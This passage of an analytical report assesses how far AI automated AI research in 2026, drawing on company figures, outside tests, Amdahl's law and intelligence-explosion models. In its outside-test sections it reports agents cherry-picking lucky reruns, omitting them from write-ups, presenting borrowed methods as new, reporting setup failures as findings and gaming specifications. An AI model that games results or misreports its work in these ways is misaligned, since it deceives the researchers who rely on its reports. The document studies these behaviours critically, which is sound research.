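The token count alone is weak evidence for that last point, because planning takes few tokens. An agent might explain a decision in 500 tokens and then write 50,000 tokens of code to carry it out. Planning would make up about 1% of its output even if it had made every decision itself. The better evidence is OpenAI's own statement that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

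Token counts also don't measure how much of a task the AI did. Ten thousand tokens on monitoring could come from an agent that watched a run alone overnight, or from one that answered an engineer's questions about it. Epoch AI's scale distinguishes these cases, and OpenAI could have learned more by using it along with the categories.

Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence is about how its staff behave, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. The most likely explanation is that agents now solve many problems that researchers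 used to take to colleagues.

Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests and estimate how long each request would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 70% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. A researcher may intervene only because they have changed their mind about what they want, but agents clearly still needed people on longer tasks.

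These success rates leave out requests whose outcome the AI judge could not determine. Many of those were probably open-ended requests, such as working out whether an odd result deserves a closer look, so the rates likely overstate how well agents do at research as a whole.

OpenAI says its measurements show that it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds closer to level 3 than level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The intervention rate is more informative than the announcement because OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result.

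### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's figure is more than 80% of merged code.

Claude can reach such a share even if people write as much code as ever. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%. The benefit to the research depends on what the extra 400 lines do.

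The amount of code is a poor measure of research output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code as before, while its research staff estimate that their output has risen only about fourfold. In July, METR (2026) suggested three reasons why code might grow faster than research. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task. It also makes people enormously faster at writing low-stakes code that they would never have written before and that may be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to their research because making it with AI is fun.

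As a rough example, suppose a researcher goes from writing 100 lines of code a day to 800, of which 300 are ordinary code and 500 are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much per line. The number of lines rises eightfold, but the value of the code rises only 3.5 times. If AI also uses two lines where a person would have used one, the value rises only 1.75 times.

Writing code is also only part of AI research. If coding used to take 40% of researchers' time and AI now writes 80% of the code, AI has taken over at most about a third of the original work. Researchers' workload falls by even less, because someone has to review the code. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

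The share of code an AI writes also doesn't show who made the decisions. Claude counts as the author of a function whether an engineer specified every step or only asked for a faster training run. The first case would be level 2 or 3 on Epoch AI's scale, and the second could be level 4. So Claude could write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and still lead only 26% of its AI R&D in August.

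Bodkin and colleagues also point out that none of the companies' measurements shows whether staff understand what AI produces. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They consider OpenAI's intervention rate the closest substitute, but a researcher who keeps asking an agent to try again until the test passes also counts as intervening. A falling intervention rate could mean that the agents need less help or that people have stopped checking.

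Anthropic ran one test that comes closer to measuring research judgment. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article describes the test as whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but the score as how often Claude "matched" the researcher's judgment. A score of 64% would mean that Claude already beats researchers at such moments under the first description, but that it chose a different step about a third of the time under the second.

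Even on the more impressive reading, the choice of moments may favour Claude. A moment may look difficult because the researcher went wrong there, which makes the researcher easy to beat. Choosing the next step in a project is also much easier than choosing which project to do.

### What staff say about their own gains

Surveys can cover all research work, including work that produces no code. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and studied records of how staff used Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them about 50% more productive. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

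They also said they would not otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with Claude. This makes the productivity estimate harder to interpret. People usually do their most valuable tasks first, so the extra work is probably worth less on average than the rest, and counting it at full value would overestimate the gain.

The fourfold estimate from March 2026 came from a survey that asked different people a different question, so the rise from 1.5 times shows only roughly how quickly the gains grew.

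People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, *Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 software developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

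The developers thus thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as without AI, when the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by roughly half. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in March, a perceived fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because AI systems are now far better and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them than the developers had. The slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people who have just finished a task can be wrong about whether AI helped at all.

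One likely reason is that time saved is easier to notice than time lost. For example, a researcher might remember that AI wrote the training code in an hour instead of three days, but forget the afternoon they spent finding out why the code used the wrong practice problems.

Records of output avoid this problem. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The study followed the same employees over time, so better hiring can't explain the increase. But employees may have adopted the tools just when they had more to produce. The study's measures of output also include code, sales and contracts, which are easier to count than useful research results.

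Anthropic has also relied on its staff's opinions to judge risk. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude had saturated most of the relevant tests. The sample is so small that if one in six of Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the conclusion, a random 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

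### How far to trust a company's own figures

Only the companies could have produced most of these figures, because no outsider could have sampled 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's records or sorted the output of OpenAI's agents. The samples are much larger than those in any interview study, and they come from the companies where the automation of AI research matters most.

The possible bias in a company's figures depends on what it uses them for. Both companies sell AI, so large productivity gains are good advertising. A steep rise in automation also strengthens the case of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for the industry to slow down. In a risk report, however, a company has reason to prefer a low figure, since a high one would warrant more precautions.

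In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's best estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public version was consistent with the best estimate but left out how close to a factor of two the company thought it might be.

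METR could notice this because Anthropic had given it inside access. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

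METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell AI models and was free to disclose the redactions.

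For now, the most reliable comparisons are between two dates at the same company, using the same method. Two such comparisons, the rise in Anthropic's index since February and the growth of every category at OpenAI since January, use different kinds of data, and both show that AI's role in research grew quickly in 2026. The companies' figures are much less useful for judging which company is ahead. OpenAI, for example, counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For Google, Bodkin and colleagues cite only a share of code, which could be the same at a company where AI leads a quarter of the research and at one where it leads none.

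## How well does AI do research when outsiders test it?

Outside researchers can give a frontier company's public models a research problem and judge the result, though they can't sample the company's records. A team led by Princeton University researchers tested models this way in summer 2026, and Epoch AI ran two tests of its own in the autumn. AI could usually write the code and run the experiments, but it was much worse at judging which ideas to pursue and what the results meant. But on problems where a program can score every attempt, AI has already beaten human researchers.

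### Inventing a training method

In October, Owen and Bye published a test of whether AI can invent a useful training method. They compared the AI's attempts with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method behind the example of training a model on its own mistakes. SDPO, developed by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), trains a model on written feedback, such as error messages, as well as on scores.

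Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, about what eight chips provide in sixteen days. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to think of a method, write the code, run the experiments, analyze the results and write them up, so the test covers all six of Epoch AI's categories. It covers Decide and Run only lightly, because Owen and Bye had already chosen the problem and the experiments were tiny by a frontier company's standards.

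The score is the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that the AI's method achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% when the methods were compared after similar amounts of training time. A more generous count gives it 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying previously known methods. Fable 5 got 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

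Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average, which looks like progress. Transcripts show that both models recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up entirely.

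The write-ups also presented the methods as new, although the models' reasoning showed they had built on existing work. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded. So someone has to check all of the AI's research, which uses up part of the time the AI saves.

Models released later had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the test much easier, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still could not match the published score, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

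The comparison holds AI to a high standard in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and most research ideas fail. Plenty of human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have found nothing. The 15% measures AI against a good human result, so a comparison with typical researchers would require giving human teams the same problem and budget.

### Answering an open research question

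Many research questions can't be scored the way a training method can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had worked on the original papers, and had spent months on the same question, to review what it produced. They call this a shadow evaluation.

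Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions and found that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. Sakana's developers, for example, submitted three papers written by AI Scientist-v2, and one passed review at a conference workshop in 2025.

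One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other involved building a detector that warns when a table's data has changed in ways that could mislead a model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting chips and full web access.

The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. Both scores are well below what NeurIPS accepts, though it rejects most human papers too. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the agent's experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought it had chosen them after the fact. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also complained that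 the papers were hard to read and added little to earlier work.

The agents went wrong early, when they dropped reasonable first ideas after small, weak experiments. Those ideas resembled the ones the human authors had begun with. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and never changed direction again, though it had more than a hundred hours left.

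Weak experiments are a bad reason to drop an idea. Suppose a new method truly adds one point, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, as in the earlier example. If the agent runs the old and new methods once each, the new method will score lower about 36% of the time. With sixteen runs of each, its average will be lower only about 8% of the time. The agents could have done more runs, since both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

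Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake in Owen and Bye's test when it gave up on SDPO, a method that works. Both tests suggest that AI is poor at telling a bad idea from a good idea that it has tested badly. This may also explain why AI can do the engineering and still fail to get a known method to work. It may write code that runs but not recognize that a disappointing result comes from the wrong settings.

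Kirgis and colleagues had the agents submit drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. The AI reviewers had found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered serious, but listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave the serious and trivial faults about the same weight.

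If AI can reliably recognize good research, companies could use its verdicts as a score for reinforcement learning, and AI might then improve quickly at the work it now does badly. This test can't show whether AI has that ability, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents did much better at Build and Run. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. In one case, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found the cause. Their success surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Humans stepped in during the runs only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing.

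The agents were also more honest than the ones in Owen and Bye's test. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents abandoned their more exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. One possible reason is that Owen and Bye's agents had a number to beat, so lucky reruns helped them directly, while the persona and detector agents had no number to inflate.

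Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the problems came from Claude or its tools. The new agent used more realistic data but again ran weak experiments and found nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. If those limits affected Owen and Bye's test, Fable 5's 2% may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from their models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in both tests, so Anthropic's limits can't explain the overall result.

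### Doing a research group's ordinary work

Most research is less ambitious than a NeurIPS paper. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and graded the output by the standard they expect of an employee. It grew out of *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks. The AI failed all three. The October version was larger, with six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

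These tasks include planning research projects, analyzing data, designing graphics and drafting short articles. They cover parts of the Decide, Design, Analyze and Communicate categories and involve some coding. But Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so the results are only indirect evidence about work at companies that build them.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong (2026) published newer results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard on one task, analyzing a data center.

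A score of 82% can overstate the share of the work that AI saves. A plan for an experiment that meets 19 of 20 criteria scores 95%, but it is useless if the one it misses is that the experiment must measure what it is supposed to measure. AI also tends to meet the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues found that it could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

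In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would have checked the setup first.

In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This preference is a problem for using AI to check AI research, since a model that favors its own work may miss its faults.

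The employee standard is strict. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, but managers revise most people's drafts. Work that needs ten minutes of corrections and work that someone has to redo from scratch both count as failures. Measuring how long an employee needs to bring each piece up to standard would show more clearly how much AI helps.

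### Beating human researchers

AI has also advanced AI research in 2026, mostly on problems with a clear score. One such problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The company Prime Intellect had agents search through training configurations on a large scale. Kirgis and colleagues list the result among the cases where AI beat expert human performance. The models are only about as capable as GPT-2, but a faster way to train them is still a research result, and anyone can check it by running the code.

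Kirgis and colleagues cite a second success that is more relevant to AI safety. Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents did better than the human researchers they were compared with, although the comparison was limited.

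*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on three models that tried to cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Fable 5 was the best at this and also at specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

OpenAI reports a success on a much larger model. According to the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from "a fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. If so, AI has already done a substantial piece of work on a frontier company's own model. But the claim comes from the company, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention it.

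Speedruns suit AI because each attempt takes only seconds or minutes, so agents can make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. A score alone isn't enough. Owen and Bye's test had one too, but each experiment required far more resources, so the agents could try fewer ideas and had to choose them better.

These successes matter more if much of a frontier company's research resembles a speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that research depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a defined score. If companies can turn most of their problems into cheap experiments with a score, AI could speed up their research considerably even if its research taste doesn't improve.

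### Which kinds of work the tests cover

The table sorts the evidence from outside tests by Epoch AI's categories. It splits Decide and Run in two because the tests cover only part of each. An empty row means none of these tests covers that work. It also includes the task in which Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations for METR.

| Category | Tests | How AI did |
|---|---|---|
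| Decide: finding ideas for a given question | Owen and Bye; Kirgis and colleagues; Hong | Reasonable first ideas, but it dropped them too early or reused existing methods |
| Decide: choosing what to study and what to scale up | | |
| Design | Kirgis and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Kinniment and colleagues | Weak experiments and hand-picked data; METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful |
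| Build | Kirgis and colleagues; Owen and Bye; speedruns | Working code with little help, and better results than humans on small models, but no full match for SDPO |
| Run: small experiments | Kirgis and colleagues | Hundreds of experiments, with nearly all faults fixed |
| Run: large training runs, chip clusters, services for users | | |
| Analyze | Owen and Bye; Kirgis and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | Conclusions that went too far; luck and setup errors reported as findings |
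| Communicate | Kirgis and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | Dense papers and cluttered graphics, but acceptable basic charts |

One row is empty because outsiders don't have a frontier company's clusters, so they can't put an AI in charge of one. The other is empty because a person had already picked the problem in every test in the table.

The table also can't be converted into automation ratings, because these tests measure how good the result is when AI works alone. An agent that writes a bad paper by itself might still be very useful to a researcher who picks the approach and rejects weak experiments. Work done that way would be a 3 on the scale, the rating Anthropic gave most of its own research in August.

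### Few cases, and models that are soon out of date

Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers in five runs, two of which were pilots. Owen and Bye used a single human method for comparison. An agent that could answer half of all such research questions would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time, so two rejections are very weak evidence of the overall success rate. The rejections were also not very surprising, because the median collaborator had estimated before the experiment that there was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

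The way the agents failed is stronger evidence than the number of failures. The scores were far from acceptable, and a different model with different software repeated most of the mistakes. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions themselves in a different way, which may have made them harsher. But other experts can check the faults they named, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews for both papers, along with the agent's paper and full logs for the persona project.

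Results like these go out of date within months. One of Epoch AI's tasks, making a basic chart, was dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent could at first complete 2.5% of a set of paid freelance projects to a client's standard. Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers.

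The tests can also become outdated. Once new models have been trained on the SDPO paper, Owen and Bye can no longer use it to test whether AI would have thought of the method. They plan to run an expanded version of the exercise, which will require a method that isn't in the next models' training data. Shadow evaluations need a steady supply of unpublished papers and of authors willing to spend days on a review. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them with newer models, including Fable 5.

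The agents' habits have changed less than their scores. In July, agents running on Opus 4.8 settled on an approach within hours and kept to it, although they never recommended acceptance when they reviewed the drafts themselves. In November, Hong found that much newer models still relied on their first attempts. An agent that dropped a failing project on the second day and spent the rest of the week on a better idea would be a more important advance than another ten points on Epoch AI's criteria.

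## Does a higher share of automated tasks mean faster research?

A higher share of automated tasks usually means faster research, but the gain can be small because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up still take as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers that split a calculation among several processors. It is known as Amdahl's law, and it also applies to research teams.

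### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of a project's original working time that goes to tasks AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster those tasks become. They now take p/s of the original time, while the other tasks still take 1 − p. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI makes 90 hours of that work ten times faster. That work now takes nine hours and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. If AI makes the same work only 1.5 times faster, it takes 60 hours, so the project takes 70 hours, which is 1.4 times faster.

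| Share of original time that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | unlimited | 10 times |
| 26% | unlimited | 1.35 times |

The shares in the table match two that Anthropic reported for August, when Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D and at least collaborated on more than 90%. The results are only illustrations, because Amdahl's law requires shares of the time tasks took before AI, and Anthropic's figures may be shares of something else, such as the number of tasks.

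### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company also said in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged.

Amdahl's law shows how both could be true. Suppose that, out of every 100 hours of research, Claude leads 26 and does them five times faster. It collaborates on another 64, which go 1.5 times faster because people still make the decisions, and the last ten take as long as before. The work now takes about 58 hours, so research is 1.7 times faster. Even if Claude did its 26 hours instantly, research would be only 1.9 times faster. But if the collaborative work went twice as fast, research would be more than twice as fast overall. With these invented numbers, Anthropic's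 speed depends less on the work Claude leads than on how much time Claude saves in the much larger share where people are still in charge.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company can therefore reach it while people still do a lot of the work. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking this kind of acceleration before full automation.

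Brinsa reports that METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the August report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The estimate has a wide margin of error, so it can't settle whether the true figure was above or below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

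METR's own estimate, from October, relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

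When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it said in its summary that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

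METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. So a company's pace can be double what it used to be but less than double what it would be without AI. This difference may explain some of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's August statement and METR's headline.

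### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, which is too pessimistic. When one kind of work takes less time, people do more of it. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of these experiments. This extra work doesn't shorten the old projects, but it may produce discoveries the company would otherwise have missed.

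Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, research goes 1.8 times faster. The simplest model in Thomas Kwa's July analysis for METR instead lets extra code partly make up for a lack of other work, so research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8.

The two approaches also differ on how much code a company would write. If every project needed a fixed amount of code for each hour of other work, instant coding could at most double the output of code, since researchers would have only twice as much time for everything else, but Anthropic's output of code rose eightfold. Kwa concludes that the mix can't be fixed, and estimates the gain in researchers' output from coding agents alone at about 2.5 times. This is convincing evidence that the mix of work changed, but weaker evidence that research gained as much,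 because researchers wouldn't have bothered to write some of the extra code by hand.

Checking AI's work reduces the speed-up. In the 100-hour project example, AI cut the work to 19 hours. If people then need 20 hours to check what it produced, the project takes 39 hours, and the speed-up falls from 5.3 times to 2.6 times. A shortage of reviewers can be worse. If reviewers can check 40 code changes a day and agents submit 100, the queue grows by 60 a day, and faster agents only make it longer. Anthropic has already found human code review to be a bottleneck.

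Automation creates more review work and may eliminate other tasks, such as writing memos. Amdahl's law could account for both changes if someone measured how long these tasks took, but a list of the tasks people did before AI leaves out most of the reviewing. The share of listed tasks that are automated could therefore rise while projects take just as long as before.

The share of work that only people can do also shrinks as AI improves. If people have to do 10% of the original work, research can go at most ten times faster, but at 5% the limit is twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model in which better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power and also reduces the human-only share. For example, if a 1% improvement in technology cuts that share by 2%, doubling the level of technology would cut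 it to about a quarter of its original size.

So a task that slows research today because it isn't automated may not slow it for long. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. The evidence for this is indirect, and some tasks may take much longer to automate than others. If people still had to choose what to study for another five years, the limit on research speed would stop rising once everything else was automated.

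### From researchers' output to the pace of AI progress

Even if researchers got four times as much done, AI wouldn't improve four times as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power. An agent may finish writing an experiment in an afternoon and then have to wait a week for chips to run it on.

Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of AI R&D is the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stayed the same and researchers worked 2.8 times faster, R&D would be 1.8 times faster. They would have to work 3.5 times faster to double the speed of R&D. This is another reason AI could more than double what Anthropic's researchers produce without doubling the company's overall pace.

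Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires more than that. Models improve because companies find better methods and because they train on more chips. If better methods used to account for half of the improvement, and the number of chips grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they accounted for two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

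Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra treats them as equally important, so the labour speed-up has to be the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her final estimate is about ten times, which is very uncertain.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Respondents may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. Still, the polls show that a twelvefold gain in personal speed is compatible with a twofold gain in the company's pace.

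### Is computing power a bottleneck?

In both calculations, each doubling of labour raises the pace of research by the same percentage, however scarce computing power becomes. Whether this is realistic is the main dispute about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI without a matching increase in chips.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research labour and computing power complement each other, so a large increase in automated researchers would soon leave too few chips for their experiments. Eth and Davidson were more optimistic that year. They argued that automated researchers could get more out of existing chips, for example by choosing experiments better, and that more efficient training methods reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

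Economists would describe this as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, so enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one without the other eventually barely speeds up research.

When computing power (K) and labour (L) matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to √(KL), which is Cotra's assumption. The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour grows while computing power stays fixed at 1.

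| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 166 | no limit |

The results are fairly close together with ten times the labour but differ enormously with a thousand times. Data from a period when research teams grew steadily may therefore be of little use for predicting what a million AI researchers could do.

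Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in their basic model, but as complements in a second model that accounted for how large the leading AI models had become.

The results conflict because the models differ on what counts as a useful experiment. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its largest AI models also need ten times as much computation to train. If experiments of a fixed size remain useful, it can run ten times as many. But if a useful experiment needs, say, a hundredth of the computation used to train the largest model, the company can run no more than before, because each one now takes ten times as much computation.

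The review of the evidence on an intelligence explosion reaches the same central question, whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows, but the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if they do. Researchers' experience gives some support to each side. One researcher Owen interviewed described methods that work only at very large scale. But companies also develop many improvements on small models first, since no company can afford to test every idea at full size.

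If computing power is not a bottleneck, the other evidence suggests that progress will accelerate. The same review cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of r, which weighs the AI labour gained from better software against how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates come from limited data and simple models, so the true values for the lower ones could be below 1.

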